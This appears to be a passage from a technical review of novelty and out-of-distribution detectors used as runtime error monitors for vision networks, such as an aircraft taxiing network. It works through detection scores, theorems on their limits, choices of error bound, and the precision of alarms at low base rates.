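1. For each of the M training images, compute the gradient g, which lists how much the estimate would change for a small change in each weight.
2. Average the matrices g gᵀ over all training images. The result is the Fisher information matrix of the training set, for an output with unit variance.
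3. Find the eigenvectors uᵢ of this matrix and their eigenvalues λᵢ. A large eigenvalue marks a change in the weights that would strongly alter the training predictions, so the training data determine the weights well in that direction.
4. At runtime, compute the gradient g for the new frame and then the score

ε² ( ‖g‖² − Σᵢ [ λᵢ / (λᵢ + 1/(2Mε²)) ] (uᵢ · g)² )

Here ε sets how far the weights may plausibly lie from zero before training, and Sharma and colleagues use ε = 1. If the gradient lies along directions that the training images covered well, the sum cancels nearly all of ‖g‖² and the score is close to zero. The sum cancels nothing if the gradient is perpendicular to all of those directions.

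The matrix in step 2 has one row and one column per weight, so for a network with a million weights it would have a trillion entries. To avoid storing the full matrix, the method multiplies it by small random matrices and adds up the results in a single pass over the data. These sums are the "sketch" in the title, and the method recovers the k largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from them. Leaving out the rest can only raise the score, so the approximation errs towards false alarms. Storing 100 eigenvectors for a million weights still takes about 400 MB at ordinary precision. Restricting the calculation to the last few layers reduces the memory needed, and it often improved the results.

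Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on three regression tasks and three classification tasks. One regression task used a model trained on red wines and tested on white, and another used the taxiing images discussed later. SCOD often separated familiar from novel inputs at least as well as the five networks did. The comparisons measured only this separation, so they did not test the premise behind the monitor, that unfamiliar inputs are "likely to result in incorrect and overconfident predictions".

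The score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the calculation covers only the final layer, and the estimate is a weighted sum of the features. The gradient with respect to those weights is then the feature vector h itself, and the formula becomes

ε² hᵀ ( I + 2Mε² S )⁻¹ h

where S is the average of h hᵀ over the training images. For large M this is approximately hᵀ S⁻¹ h / (2M), which is a squared Mahalanobis distance measured from zero and divided by 2M. Sharma and colleagues always include at least two layers, so their score can differ from this.

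Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the loss curves more sharply around the trained weights for novel images than for familiar ones, as such methods assume. On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was about 6 times higher for novel images with related content and 17 times higher for very different ones, such as house numbers. For ImageNet the factors were only 1.7 and 2.8.

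They then built a cheaper detector from the curvature of the energy function with respect to the features. Leaving out a normalisation step, its core is

Σ_c p_c ‖ w_c − w̄ ‖²

where p_c is the softmax probability of class c, w_c holds the final layer's weights for that class, and w̄ is the average of the w_c weighted by the probabilities. The expression is large when the network divides its probability among very different classes. It raised the average AUROC by 1.63% over earlier methods on standard image classification benchmarks. It has no use for a regression network, though, because a single output has p = 1 and w = w̄, so this core is zero for every frame.

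### A harmless frame with the higher score

A small example shows how these scores can go wrong in regression. Suppose a taxiing network has two features, which are uncorrelated and normally distributed with mean 0 over 50,000 training frames. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1. The network's estimate in metres is the first feature.

In two new frames the plane is on the centreline, so the correct estimate is 0. In frame A, an irrelevant change, such as an unusual shade of grass, moves the second feature to 0.5. In frame B, a stray marking moves the first feature to 2.

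| | Frame A | Frame B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0) |
| Estimate | 0 m | 2 m |
| Perception error | 0 m | 2 m |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 2 |
| Distance to the nearest training frame | about 0.15 | about 0.005 |
| Box around the training values | outside | inside |
| Curvature score, final layer only | 0.00025 | 0.00004 |

All four scores rank the harmless frame as more novel. In 50,000 training frames, the extreme values of a normally distributed feature lie about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean. The box therefore extends to about 4.2 for the first feature and 0.42 for the second, so frame A falls outside it and frame B falls well inside.

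Counting only feature changes that affect the estimate would rank the two frames correctly, because it would ignore the second feature and give frame A a score of 0 and frame B a score of 2. But the score would then measure only how far the estimate is from its average, so a correct estimate for a plane that really is 2 m from the line would also score 2.

Grouping the training frames by position, to imitate a classifier's classes, does not help either. Training frames taken 2 m from the line have features close to (2, 0), so frame B would fall in the middle of that group. The stray marking produces the same features as a real displacement, so no function of those features can tell the two apart.

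The numbers are invented, and a real disturbance often changes many features at once. Darkness, for example, could shift the estimate and also push several other features out of range, and the alarm would then be correct. Measurements are needed to show whether errors usually come with these other changes.

### Missing and irrelevant features

Both weaknesses in the example also appear in real classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues looked for them in four networks trained on ImageNet, using three sets of out-of-distribution images: objects outside the ImageNet classes, textures, and plants and animals.

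To measure how much information the features contain, they first trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of familiar images from those of foreign ones, using labelled examples of both. A real monitor has no such examples, so they treat the oracle's performance as a stand-in for the best that any feature-based score could achieve. On the harder collections, the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images, its AUROC was more than 5% below the maximum.

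To measure how much irrelevant features weaken detection, they then reduced the feature vectors to between 32 and 256 principal directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC against a particular foreign collection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The gain depended on knowing the foreign images in advance, so an engineer who has only training images could not make this choice. The 32 directions that worked best against the foreign objects made the score much worse at detecting textures and at detecting plants and animals.

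The clearest failure involved a much smaller network, trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified familiar images with 95% accuracy. When Li, Lu and colleagues gave it pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. A taxiing network could have the same gap if its training images contain only one painted line, because training would not require features that distinguish the centreline from other markings.

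The logit scores did no better. Li, Lu and colleagues ran 14 networks on the same three collections, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. On average, the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the foreign images, and the energy score and two other logit scores also missed more than 60%. Familiar images that showed several objects at once got high uncertainty. Foreign images of striped textures got about the same confidence as ordinary images.

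They also examined popular remedies such as outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of foreign images. It improved detection on most collections but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. That would be a bad trade for a network whose estimates steer a vehicle, because rain and darkness are changes of this kind.

They object to scores based on uncertainty about the weights because more training data reduces that uncertainty without reducing the number of novel images in the world. In their test, such a score got worse as the training set grew. This may matter less for SCOD, because in the final-layer formula above, more data of the same kind divides all the scores by roughly the same factor, which leaves the order of the frames unchanged.

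These experiments test how well a score detects images unlike the training data, and most of the field defines its task that way. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for detecting inputs outside the training categories. It lists detecting wrong answers on familiar data as a separate problem with its own methods.

### Mahalanobis++ and Vendi scores

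Mueller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ (2025) changes one step of the older method by dividing each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and the covariance matrix. Pasarkar and Dieng report that this makes detection more reliable across different kinds of network. They tested it in a relative version, which also subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all training images. The subtraction should remove variation that all classes share.

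Their own method starts from the Vendi score, which measures the diversity of a set. It works like an effective number of different items, so N identical images score 1 and N completely dissimilar ones score N. The version they use for each class is

VS₂ = 1 / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the images, scaled to add up to one. The novelty of a frame with respect to a class is the increase in log VS₂ when the frame joins that class's training images. The full score adds up these increases over the likeliest classes, weighted by the softmax probabilities, and can subtract a similar term for the whole training set. To save time, the method keeps only the largest eigenvalue of each class and its eigenvector u_c, so a frame's features h (scaled to length 1) enter each term only through (u_c · h)².

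Pasarkar and Dieng compared the scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ImageNet results below are averages over three networks and five collections of foreign images. The miss rate is again for a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images.

| Score | Foreign images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.6% | 0.817 |
| Nearest neighbour | 53.3% | 0.791 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 45.1% | 0.868 |
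| Vendi novelty score | 39.0% | 0.885 |

This is progress, but the Vendi score still missed 76% of the images in the hardest collection. The Vendi score was faster than the Mahalanobis score, taking 0.78 milliseconds per image with ResNet-50, including the time to run the network, compared with 64.66 milliseconds. The Mahalanobis score has to compute a distance for each of 1,000 classes, so most of that difference should disappear for a network with only one mean. The Vendi score also worked about as well with 1% of the training images as with all of them.

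Both repairs depend on classes, so neither transfers unchanged to a regression network. With a single group of training frames, the two distances in the relative Mahalanobis score are equal, so every frame would score zero unless an engineer dropped the subtraction. The fast Vendi score would then depend only on the angle between a frame's features and one fixed direction, so keeping more eigenvectors would make sense. Pasarkar and Dieng tested only image classifiers, with foreign images as the novel inputs, so their results do not show how either score behaves when the error is in metres.

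## When novelty limits the error and when it says nothing about it

Using a novelty score as an error alarm assumes that novelty is linked to perception error. Simple models show how strong this link must be, and several theorems give conditions under which it exists.

### The best possible ranking

Let r(x) be the probability that frame x is a violation, given everything visible in the frame. If operators can accept alarms on 4% of frames, the monitor with the highest expected number of violations caught flags the 4% of frames with the highest r(x). If a monitor flags frame A and ignores frame B, although r(B) is higher than r(A), swapping the two catches more violations in expectation with the same number of alarms. The same argument works for any share of alarms.

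A novelty score performs equally well only if it ranks the frames in the same order. Its scale doesn't matter. For example, taking the logarithm of a distance leaves the order unchanged. The table below gives made-up numbers for 10,000 taxiing frames.

| Kind of frame | Frames | Chance of a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim early morning (novel) | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Crossing with another runway (familiar) | 400 | 20% | 80 |
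| Tyre mark (novel) | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Everything else (familiar) | 9,200 | 0.5% | 46 |

With a limit of 400 alarms, a score that ranks frames purely by novelty flags only novel frames and catches 82 of the 208 violations (39%). Ranking by r(x) flags the morning frames and half of the crossing frames, and catches about 120 violations (58%).

The network always gives the same estimate for the same frame, so if each frame could come from only one true position, r(x) would always be 0 or 1. The best monitor would then be what Guérin and colleagues call the perfect monitor, which raises an alarm on exactly the frames that the network gets wrong. A score that uses only the image ranks the frames the same way for every network, so in general it cannot give the best ranking for all of them.

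By Bayes' rule, r(x) has the same form as the probability of novelty, with violations in place of novel frames:

r(x) = b · p(x | violation) / p(x)

Here b is the base rate, the share of all frames that are violations, and p(x) is the density of all the frames the vehicle meets. A density model again approximates only the denominator. Ranking frames by low density is optimal if the numerator is constant, meaning that violations are spread evenly over the space of possible images. Violations that cluster where training frames are common, like those at the crossing, break this assumption.

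*Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) provides some evidence that a classifier's errors tend to occur where a density model fitted to its features assigns low probability. Shao, Song and Ermon used this tendency to detect mistakes on ordinary test images, out-of-distribution images and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. The tendency makes a score better than chance, but it does not determine how many violations the score misses.

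### The ceiling of a perfect novelty detector

Now suppose a detector separates novel frames from familiar ones without a single mistake. Let q be the share of frames that are novel, v the violation rate on novel frames and u the violation rate on familiar frames. If the detector raises an alarm on exactly the novel frames, the share of all violations that it catches is

qv / ( qv + (1 − q)u )

Its precision, the share of alarms that are violations, is v.

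Suppose 2% of frames are novel (q), and violations occur in 30% of novel frames (v) and 1% of familiar ones (u). Out of 10,000 frames, the 200 novel ones contain 60 violations and the 9,800 familiar ones contain 98, so the detector catches 60 of 158 violations, or 38%. A violation is 30 times as likely in a novel frame as in a familiar one, but most violations are in familiar frames because those are far more common. At this q, the detector would catch more than half of the violations only if v were more than 49 times u.

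| Novel frames (q) | Violations among novel frames (v) | Violations among familiar frames (u) | Violations caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 38% | 30% |
| 2% | 100% | 1% | 67% | 100% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.1% | 86% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 1% | 97% | 30% |

Even with v = 100%, as for a classifier that is given only foreign classes, the detector misses a third of the violations. Improving the network on familiar frames helps the monitor more: cutting u to 0.1% raises the share caught to 86%. The last row has the same network and detector as the first, but half of the frames are novel. An engineer who tested the monitor on such a mixture would see it catch 97% of violations and could easily expect the same on the taxiway, where it would catch 38%.

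A real score can exceed the ceiling, because its threshold also flags some familiar frames. If it flags 5% of them at random, it raises 490 more alarms and catches about 5 more violations. This increases the share caught to 41% but lowers precision from 30% to about 9%. The score does better if familiar frames with larger errors also tend to score higher, as slightly blurred frames might. A later section discusses the ceiling that Guérin and colleagues measured for real classifiers.

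### Identical images with different errors

The ceiling depends on the violation rates, which can change without any change in the images. Suppose a mechanic moves the aircraft's camera 2 m further out along the wing, nobody updates the software, and no part of the aircraft is in view. When the plane is 2 m to one side of the centreline, the camera is where it used to be when the plane was on the line, so it takes the same picture. The network estimates 0 m and the controller makes no correction. The plane settles 2 m from the line, outside Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, even though every frame it takes there is familiar.

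Novelty scores cannot detect an incorrectly fitted camera when its images are identical to those from a correctly fitted one. Scores based on features, gradients or a whole sequence of frames all depend on the pixels, so they have the same values for both cameras, although the error is 2 m with the incorrectly fitted camera and 0 m with the other. Detecting the fault requires information from outside the images, such as a satellite position or one surveyed measurement.

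Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version for classifiers in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. In their setting, an engineer knows the exact distributions of the labelled training data and of the unlabelled images in the new conditions. Without assumptions about the classifier, this information determines its accuracy in the new conditions only if it also determines p(y | x), the distribution of correct labels for each new image. Estimating the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

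Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on an assumption about how the data has changed. Two common assumptions are covariate shift, where p(y | x) stays the same and only the frequency of different images changes, and label shift, where the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same and only the frequency of the classes changes.

Suppose an obstacle detector raises a warning whenever a dark shape appears on the runway. In the training data, 10% of frames contain an obstacle. A dark shape appears in 90% of those frames and, because of shadows, in 10% of the others. The detector is therefore wrong on 10% of these frames, and half of the frames with a dark shape contain an obstacle.

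In the new conditions, dark shapes appear in 50% of frames. Under label shift, this is because obstacles are now in half of all frames, and the detector is still wrong on 10% of frames. Under covariate shift, half of the dark shapes are still shadows, so the detector is wrong on about 26% of frames. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so a method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption gets it wrong under the other.

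Covariate shift is the natural assumption for rain and darkness, and it lets an engineer estimate the new error rate by reweighting labelled training frames. Each frame is weighted in proportion to p_new(x) / p_train(x), so if crossings become three times as common, each error at a crossing counts three times as much. This works only if every new image could also have occurred in training. Engineers want a novelty monitor for the kinds of frames that the training data lack entirely, but for those frames p_train(x) = 0, so there are no labelled frames to reweight.

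Garg and colleagues also propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a threshold on the classifier's confidence so that the share of labelled validation images below the threshold equals the error rate on those images. In new conditions, the predicted error rate is the share of images below the same threshold. Across a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were 2 to 4 times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their theorem implies that the method must fail on some kinds of shift, and they acknowledge this.

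The method predicts how many images the classifier gets wrong, but a runtime monitor has to identify which ones. If 25 of 100 images fall below the threshold and the classifier gets 25 wrong, the estimate is exact even if no image is in both groups.

### How smoothness turns distance into an error bound

Distance from the training data does limit the error under one strong assumption, that nothing changes abruptly. Let N(x) be the network's estimate for frame x and T(x) the true position. Suppose that N changes by at most L₁ metres and T by at most L₂ metres when the image moves by one unit of distance. Let x₀ be the nearest training frame, at distance d, where the network's error is e₀. Going from x to x₀ and back gives

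|N(x) − T(x)| ≤ |N(x) − N(x₀)| + |N(x₀) − T(x₀)| + |T(x₀) − T(x)| ≤ e₀ + (L₁ + L₂) d

The error is therefore at most e₀ + (L₁ + L₂)d metres, where d is the nearest-neighbour distance. Suppose e₀ is 0.3 m and the allowed error is 1.3 m. If L₁ + L₂ is 0.05 m per unit of distance, no frame with d up to 20 can exceed the allowed error. If it is 5 m per unit, this holds only up to d = 0.2. The error may still be small beyond that distance, so the monitor can raise false alarms, but it will not miss a violation.

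The assumption also requires that T exists and stays fixed, so that each image has one true position. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, consider this reasonable for a dashboard camera if the surroundings have enough features to make every camera pose look different. Refitting the camera violates the assumption because the same image then corresponds to a new position.

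Networks that work on images are probably much closer to the second case. In the earlier example of a greyscale image of 60 by 160 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a stray painted line that covers 150 pixels and is 0.4 brighter than the road changes the image by a distance of √(150 × 0.4²) ≈ 4.9. If the network mistakes the line for the centreline and its estimate jumps by 5 m, L₁ is at least 1, and the guarantee covers distances of at most 1.

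Ordinary frames are further away than that. If shadows or asphalt texture change every pixel by 0.05, the distance also comes to √(9,600 × 0.05²) ≈ 4.9. A harmless new frame can therefore be as far from its nearest training frame as one with a misleading line, and the bound for both is about 5 m.

Adversarial images make the constant larger still. Suppose an attacker can find a pattern that changes each pixel by 0.01 and moves the estimate by 5 m. The pattern has a length of about 1, so L₁ is at least 5 and the guarantee holds only up to a distance of 0.2. Spread over all pixels, that distance is a change of 0.002 each, less than one brightness step in an ordinary 256-level image file. L₁ has to cover the worst direction, even though the weather may never produce this pattern.

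If distance is measured between features and the estimate is a weighted sum of them, L₁ is easy to compute from the weights. But the true position may not be a smooth function of the features, or a function of them at all. In the earlier example, a stray marking produced the same features as a real 2 m displacement, so the error was 2 m even though the feature distance was zero.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, instead measure distance between the vehicle's true states. They assume that the perception error changes by at most S per unit of displacement around each training state, which gives a bound of the same form. To estimate S, they collect additional labelled frames around each training state, take the steepest observed change in error and add a margin for the gaps between samples. If the state has two numbers and the samples are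 spaced at a tenth of the radius, this takes roughly 10² frames per training state. The same spacing across 9,600 pixels would take 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ frames.

They then show how a suitable controller can keep the vehicle close to states from the training data, where the bound holds, and illustrate this in the CARLA driving simulator. The distance depends on the true state, which is hidden, so the approach does not yield a runtime monitor. The main analysis also assumes that the image depends only on the state. They extend it to noise that changes the estimate by a limited amount, but this may not cover fog that makes the network lose the centreline.

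Dean and Recht replace the network with a simple method that has a bound at each frame. The estimate is a weighted average of the recorded positions of all training frames within a distance γ of the new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at a given frame is no more than

γL + (σ/√s) √( ln( p²√s / δ ) )

where L is the slope of the true mapping, σ limits the noise in the recorded positions, p is the number of quantities estimated and s is the total weight of the nearby training frames. With γL = 0.5 m, σ = 0.5 m, p = 2 and δ = 0.01, a frame with s = 100 has a bound of 0.64 m and one with s = 4 has a bound of 1.15 m. A lack of nearby training frames directly weakens the guarantee, as a novelty monitor assumes.

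The bound requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of quantities estimated, and L is difficult to measure. Dean and Recht still need a bound at each frame because a low average error does not guarantee stability. They construct an unstable system whose perception is perfect within its normal range except at a single point. A reference path through this point drives the system out of the range, and its state then grows without limit, although the average error over the range is zero. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) combines a similar bound from nearby training data with a constraint on the commands that keeps the system inside a safe set.

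A Gaussian process gives a less pessimistic version of the distance bound. It treats the true mapping as random and assumes that the positions for two images are more strongly correlated the closer the images are. Its variance for a new frame x is

k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where k(x, x) is the variance before any data, the vector k holds the assumed covariances between the new frame and each training frame, K holds those among the training frames and σ² is the variance of the noise in the recorded positions. This adds two things to the nearest-neighbour distance. It combines the information from all nearby frames, and it gives a typical error in metres instead of a worst case.

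The variance is only as reliable as the assumed correlation. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 m before any data, and the only training frame has an exactly known position and lies at distance 2 from a new frame. With the usual bell-shaped correlation, the standard deviation at the new frame is 0.5 m if the length scale is 20 and 4.0 m if it is 2. The length scale plays much the same role as L₁ + L₂ and is just as hard to know for images.

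The formula also contains no recorded positions, so once an engineer has fixed the correlation, the variance depends only on the images. This makes it a novelty score with units. It describes the error of the Gaussian process's own prediction, and a separate network can be much more or less accurate on the same frame.

### When a detector can learn to recognise novelty

The ceiling formula assumes a perfect novelty detector, and some theorists have asked whether any algorithm could come close to one. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a learning problem. The algorithm trains only on familiar images with their labels and must produce a rule that recognises novel images and classifies familiar ones. As the training set grows, the rule's performance must approach the best achievable. A single algorithm must do this for every combination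 of familiar and novel images under consideration.

If nothing restricts which familiar and novel distributions can occur together, no algorithm can learn to detect novelty. Suppose some image can occur both as a familiar and as a novel one. Whether a detector should flag it depends on which case is more common, and the training set has no information about that. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this impossibility for both error rates and the AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

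Fang and colleagues prove that, even without such overlap, detection remains impossible if the available rules have finite VC dimension, can flag any given image and can accept infinitely many. The VC dimension is the largest number of images that the rules can sort in every possible way. A finite value guarantees success in ordinary learning but not here, because a finite training set always leaves gaps where the novel images may lie.

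Fang and colleagues' positive results need further conditions. For fully connected networks, when familiar and novel data do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this, but a greyscale image of 60 by 160 pixels has 256⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible values, so the result is probably of little use for any real training set. Detection can also succeed when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work universally.

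Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that part of this pessimism comes from the definition. Fang and colleagues require one training-set size that is enough for every combination. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker requirement, that the algorithm eventually succeeds on each combination but may need a different number of images for each.

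| Assumption about familiar and novel images | Eventual success | One training-set size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| A known minimum distance between them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of either group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
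| No overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | Not guaranteed in two or more dimensions | Not guaranteed |
| The same, and familiar images have a density | Yes | Not guaranteed |

In the first case, they disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues with a set of rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. The set's VC dimension is only 1, but no amount of familiar data reveals which number is missing.

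The result that assumes a minimum distance between novel and familiar images is the most relevant to practice. If every novel image lies further than τ from every familiar one, the algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training image without ever accepting a novel image. As the training set grows, the accepted images cover more of the familiar region. This rule is the nearest-neighbour score with its threshold set to τ.

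The number of training images needed can be enormous, however. If the familiar region is a cube ten times as wide as τ in each of 100 features, covering it takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ images. Real images occupy only a small part of such a space, so the number actually needed is presumably far lower. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind.

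The theorems are about novelty, and how much they imply about error depends on the network's task. Fang and colleagues define novel images as images from unknown classes, which means v = 100% in the ceiling formula. For a taxiing network, v can be much lower, so even a detector that meets all the conditions would raise false alarms.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Density models have another problem that does not depend on the size of the training set. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even an exact density can rank images in any order, depending on how the images are encoded. Re-encoding an image with an invertible function divides its density by the factor by which the function stretches the space around it, as in the formula for flows.

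Suppose the only measurement of a frame is its average brightness m, between 0 and 1, with density 2m. A dark frame with m = 0.1 has density 0.2 and a bright one with m = 0.9 has density 1.8, so the dark frame counts as more novel. Recording m² instead divides the density by the stretching factor 2m, which makes it 1 everywhere, so no frame counts as more novel than another. If one records m⁴, the density is 1/(2m²), which is 50 for the dark frame and 0.62 for the bright one, so the ranking reverses. All three measurements contain the same information. Such changes are routine in image processing, where converting stored pixel values to light intensity involves a power of about 2.2.

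Le Lan and Dinh prove that this works in any number of dimensions. For almost any continuous score, there is an invertible re-encoding in which the exact density equals that score. Requiring the re-encoded data to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard normal, does not help, because in two or more dimensions a re-encoding can still swap the densities of any two chosen points. Typicality tests have the same weakness. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a case in which a change of variables moves rare signals to values where the ordinary data are dense, so a search for low density would miss them.

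Le Lan and Dinh argue that an encoding is arbitrary even when engineers do not choose it to fool the monitor, because camera sensors, contrast processing and downsampling all shape it for other purposes. An engineer who relies on density in pixel space or feature space assumes that this particular encoding happens to suit the task.

Another objection is that if no image is possible under both the familiar and the novel distribution, an exact density is zero on every novel image in any encoding. The failures of real models would then have to come from imperfect fitting. Le Lan and Dinh discuss concurrent work that reaches this conclusion, but they doubt the premise, because even slight Gaussian noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions.

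The disagreement is partly about how to split a flow's failure into its causes. *Resultant* describes an analysis that separates a model's average log-likelihood on a set of images into a mismatch and an entropy:

average log p = −(mismatch between the images and the model) − (entropy of the images)

Simple images have low entropy, so they can get a high likelihood even when they match the model badly. Re-encoding the images changes their entropy but not their mismatch with the model, which suggests that a monitor should use the mismatch. But entropy and mismatch are both averages over a set of images, so neither can score a single frame.

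Le Lan and Dinh favour density ratios, such as the likelihood ratio against a background model that Ren and colleagues used. Changing the encoding multiplies both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. This also holds for r(x), since the formula above is a ratio of densities. The engineer still has to choose the background distribution, which for an error monitor should be the distribution of violations. Learning that distribution requires labelled examples of the network's failures.

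## Defining a violation and measuring a monitor

To label a frame as a violation, an engineer needs the true state at the moment the camera captured it and a bound on the allowed error. Both involve choices that can affect which of two monitors looks better.

### Measuring the true state

True states are easiest to get from a simulator, and *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) describes a typical procedure. Two drones take pictures from randomly chosen relative positions in the AirSim simulator, and a vision system estimates their relative position from the pictures. The researchers then compare this estimate with the relative position stored in the simulator.

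On a real taxiway, engineers can use survey-grade satellite positioning, which relies on corrections from a fixed ground station and is accurate to a few centimetres. Timing can add a larger error. A plane that taxis at 5 m/s and at 10 degrees to the centreline moves sideways at 0.87 m/s, so if the position record lags the camera by 0.2 seconds, the measured perception error is off by 17 cm. This hardly matters on a frame with an error of 3 m, but it can change the label of a frame whose error is close to the bound.

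### Choosing the bound

TaxiNet has two outputs, so its bound has to cover both. One option is a separate limit for each, such as 1 m of cross-track error and 5 degrees of heading error. Another is a single limit on a norm, which combines the two after dividing each by its own limit:

√( (e_p / 1 m)² + (e_θ / 5°)² ) ≤ 1

Here e_p and e_θ are the perception errors in cross-track position and heading. A frame with errors of 0.9 m and 4.5 degrees is within both separate limits, but the norm is 1.27, so it is a violation under the second rule.

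Neither rule accounts for how the controller uses the estimates. In the steering formula of Katz and colleagues, a cross-track error of 1.1 m and a heading error of −1.85 degrees cancel, because 0.74 × 1.1 = 0.44 × 1.85. The steering command on that frame is exactly right, although the cross-track error exceeds the 1 m limit.

For object detectors, the bound is usually a minimum intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. IoU is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) required 0.7 for runway detection during landing because the application is safety-critical. If a runway is 100 pixels wide and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, which is correct under the usual rule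 but a violation under theirs. They also counted the whole image as wrong if it contained any false detection or missed runway.

The bound can also vary with the state. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* uses a bound that widens as the drones move apart, because a single worst-case bound can be too conservative. The bound widened much faster in fog, and in the thickest fog it was too wide for the safety theorem to apply.

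That bound came from measured errors. An engineer could always eliminate violations by widening such a bound until it contained every measured error, but the controller might not be safe with errors that large. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) also starts from data, learning a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that used this set landed a quadcopter safely where a baseline without it failed. If such a set contains the true value 95% of the time, about 5% of frames are violations by design. A safety proof should start with the error the controller can tolerate. Li and colleagues mention earlier work on landing that computed this tolerable range and then searched for states in which the perception error exceeded it.

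The choice of error bound can reverse the ranking of two monitors. In a made-up test of 1,000 frames, 900 ordinary frames have errors of about 0.2 m, 80 dusk frames about 0.8 m, and 20 frames of a runway crossing about 2.5 m. Two monitors each raise 100 alarms. Monitor A scores brightness and flags all the dusk frames and 20 ordinary ones. Monitor B scores feature distance and flags all the crossing frames and 80 ordinary ones. With a bound of 0.5 m, A catches 80 of the 100 violations and B catches 20. With a bound of 2 m, only the 20 crossing frames are violations, and B catches all of them while A catches none.

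| Error bound | Violations | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 m | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 m | 0 | undefined | undefined |

A paper would recommend A if it reported only the first row and B if it reported only the second. Researchers should therefore report results over a range of bounds, with the number of violations at each, and mark the bound that the safety proof requires. The results will then still be useful if a later change to the controller changes the tolerable error.

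### Frames and runs

Because a single violation breaks the safety proof, the first one in a run matters more than those after it. If a run has 40 violations in a row and the monitor misses the first ten but raises an alarm on the other 30, it catches 75% of the violating frames, but at one frame a second its alarm comes ten seconds late. The later frames would also have been different if the monitor had raised an alarm on the first violation, because the fallback would have taken control.

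A monitor's false-alarm rate is higher when counted per run than per frame. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless frames, a run of 30 such frames has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the frames are independent. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real chance is lower, but probably still well above 5%.

A sensible run-level measure is the share of runs with violations in which the alarm came no later than the first violation. It needs a limit on how early an alarm may come, because otherwise a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would score perfectly.

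### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of violations on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless frames on which it does. Precision is the share of alarms that are violations. Recall does not weight violations by size, so a missed error of 9 m counts the same as one just outside the bound.

Violations may be very rare in operation. Suppose they occur on 0.1% of frames, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 frames there are 100 violations, and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900 frames, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. At one frame a second, 100,000 frames cover about 28 hours of taxiing, with a false alarm about every 20 seconds.

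In general, with recall R, false-alarm rate F and base rate b,

precision = R b / ( R b + F (1 − b) )

| Base rate | Precision of the same monitor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |

For half of the alarms to be correct at the lowest base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one false alarm per 1,050 harmless frames.

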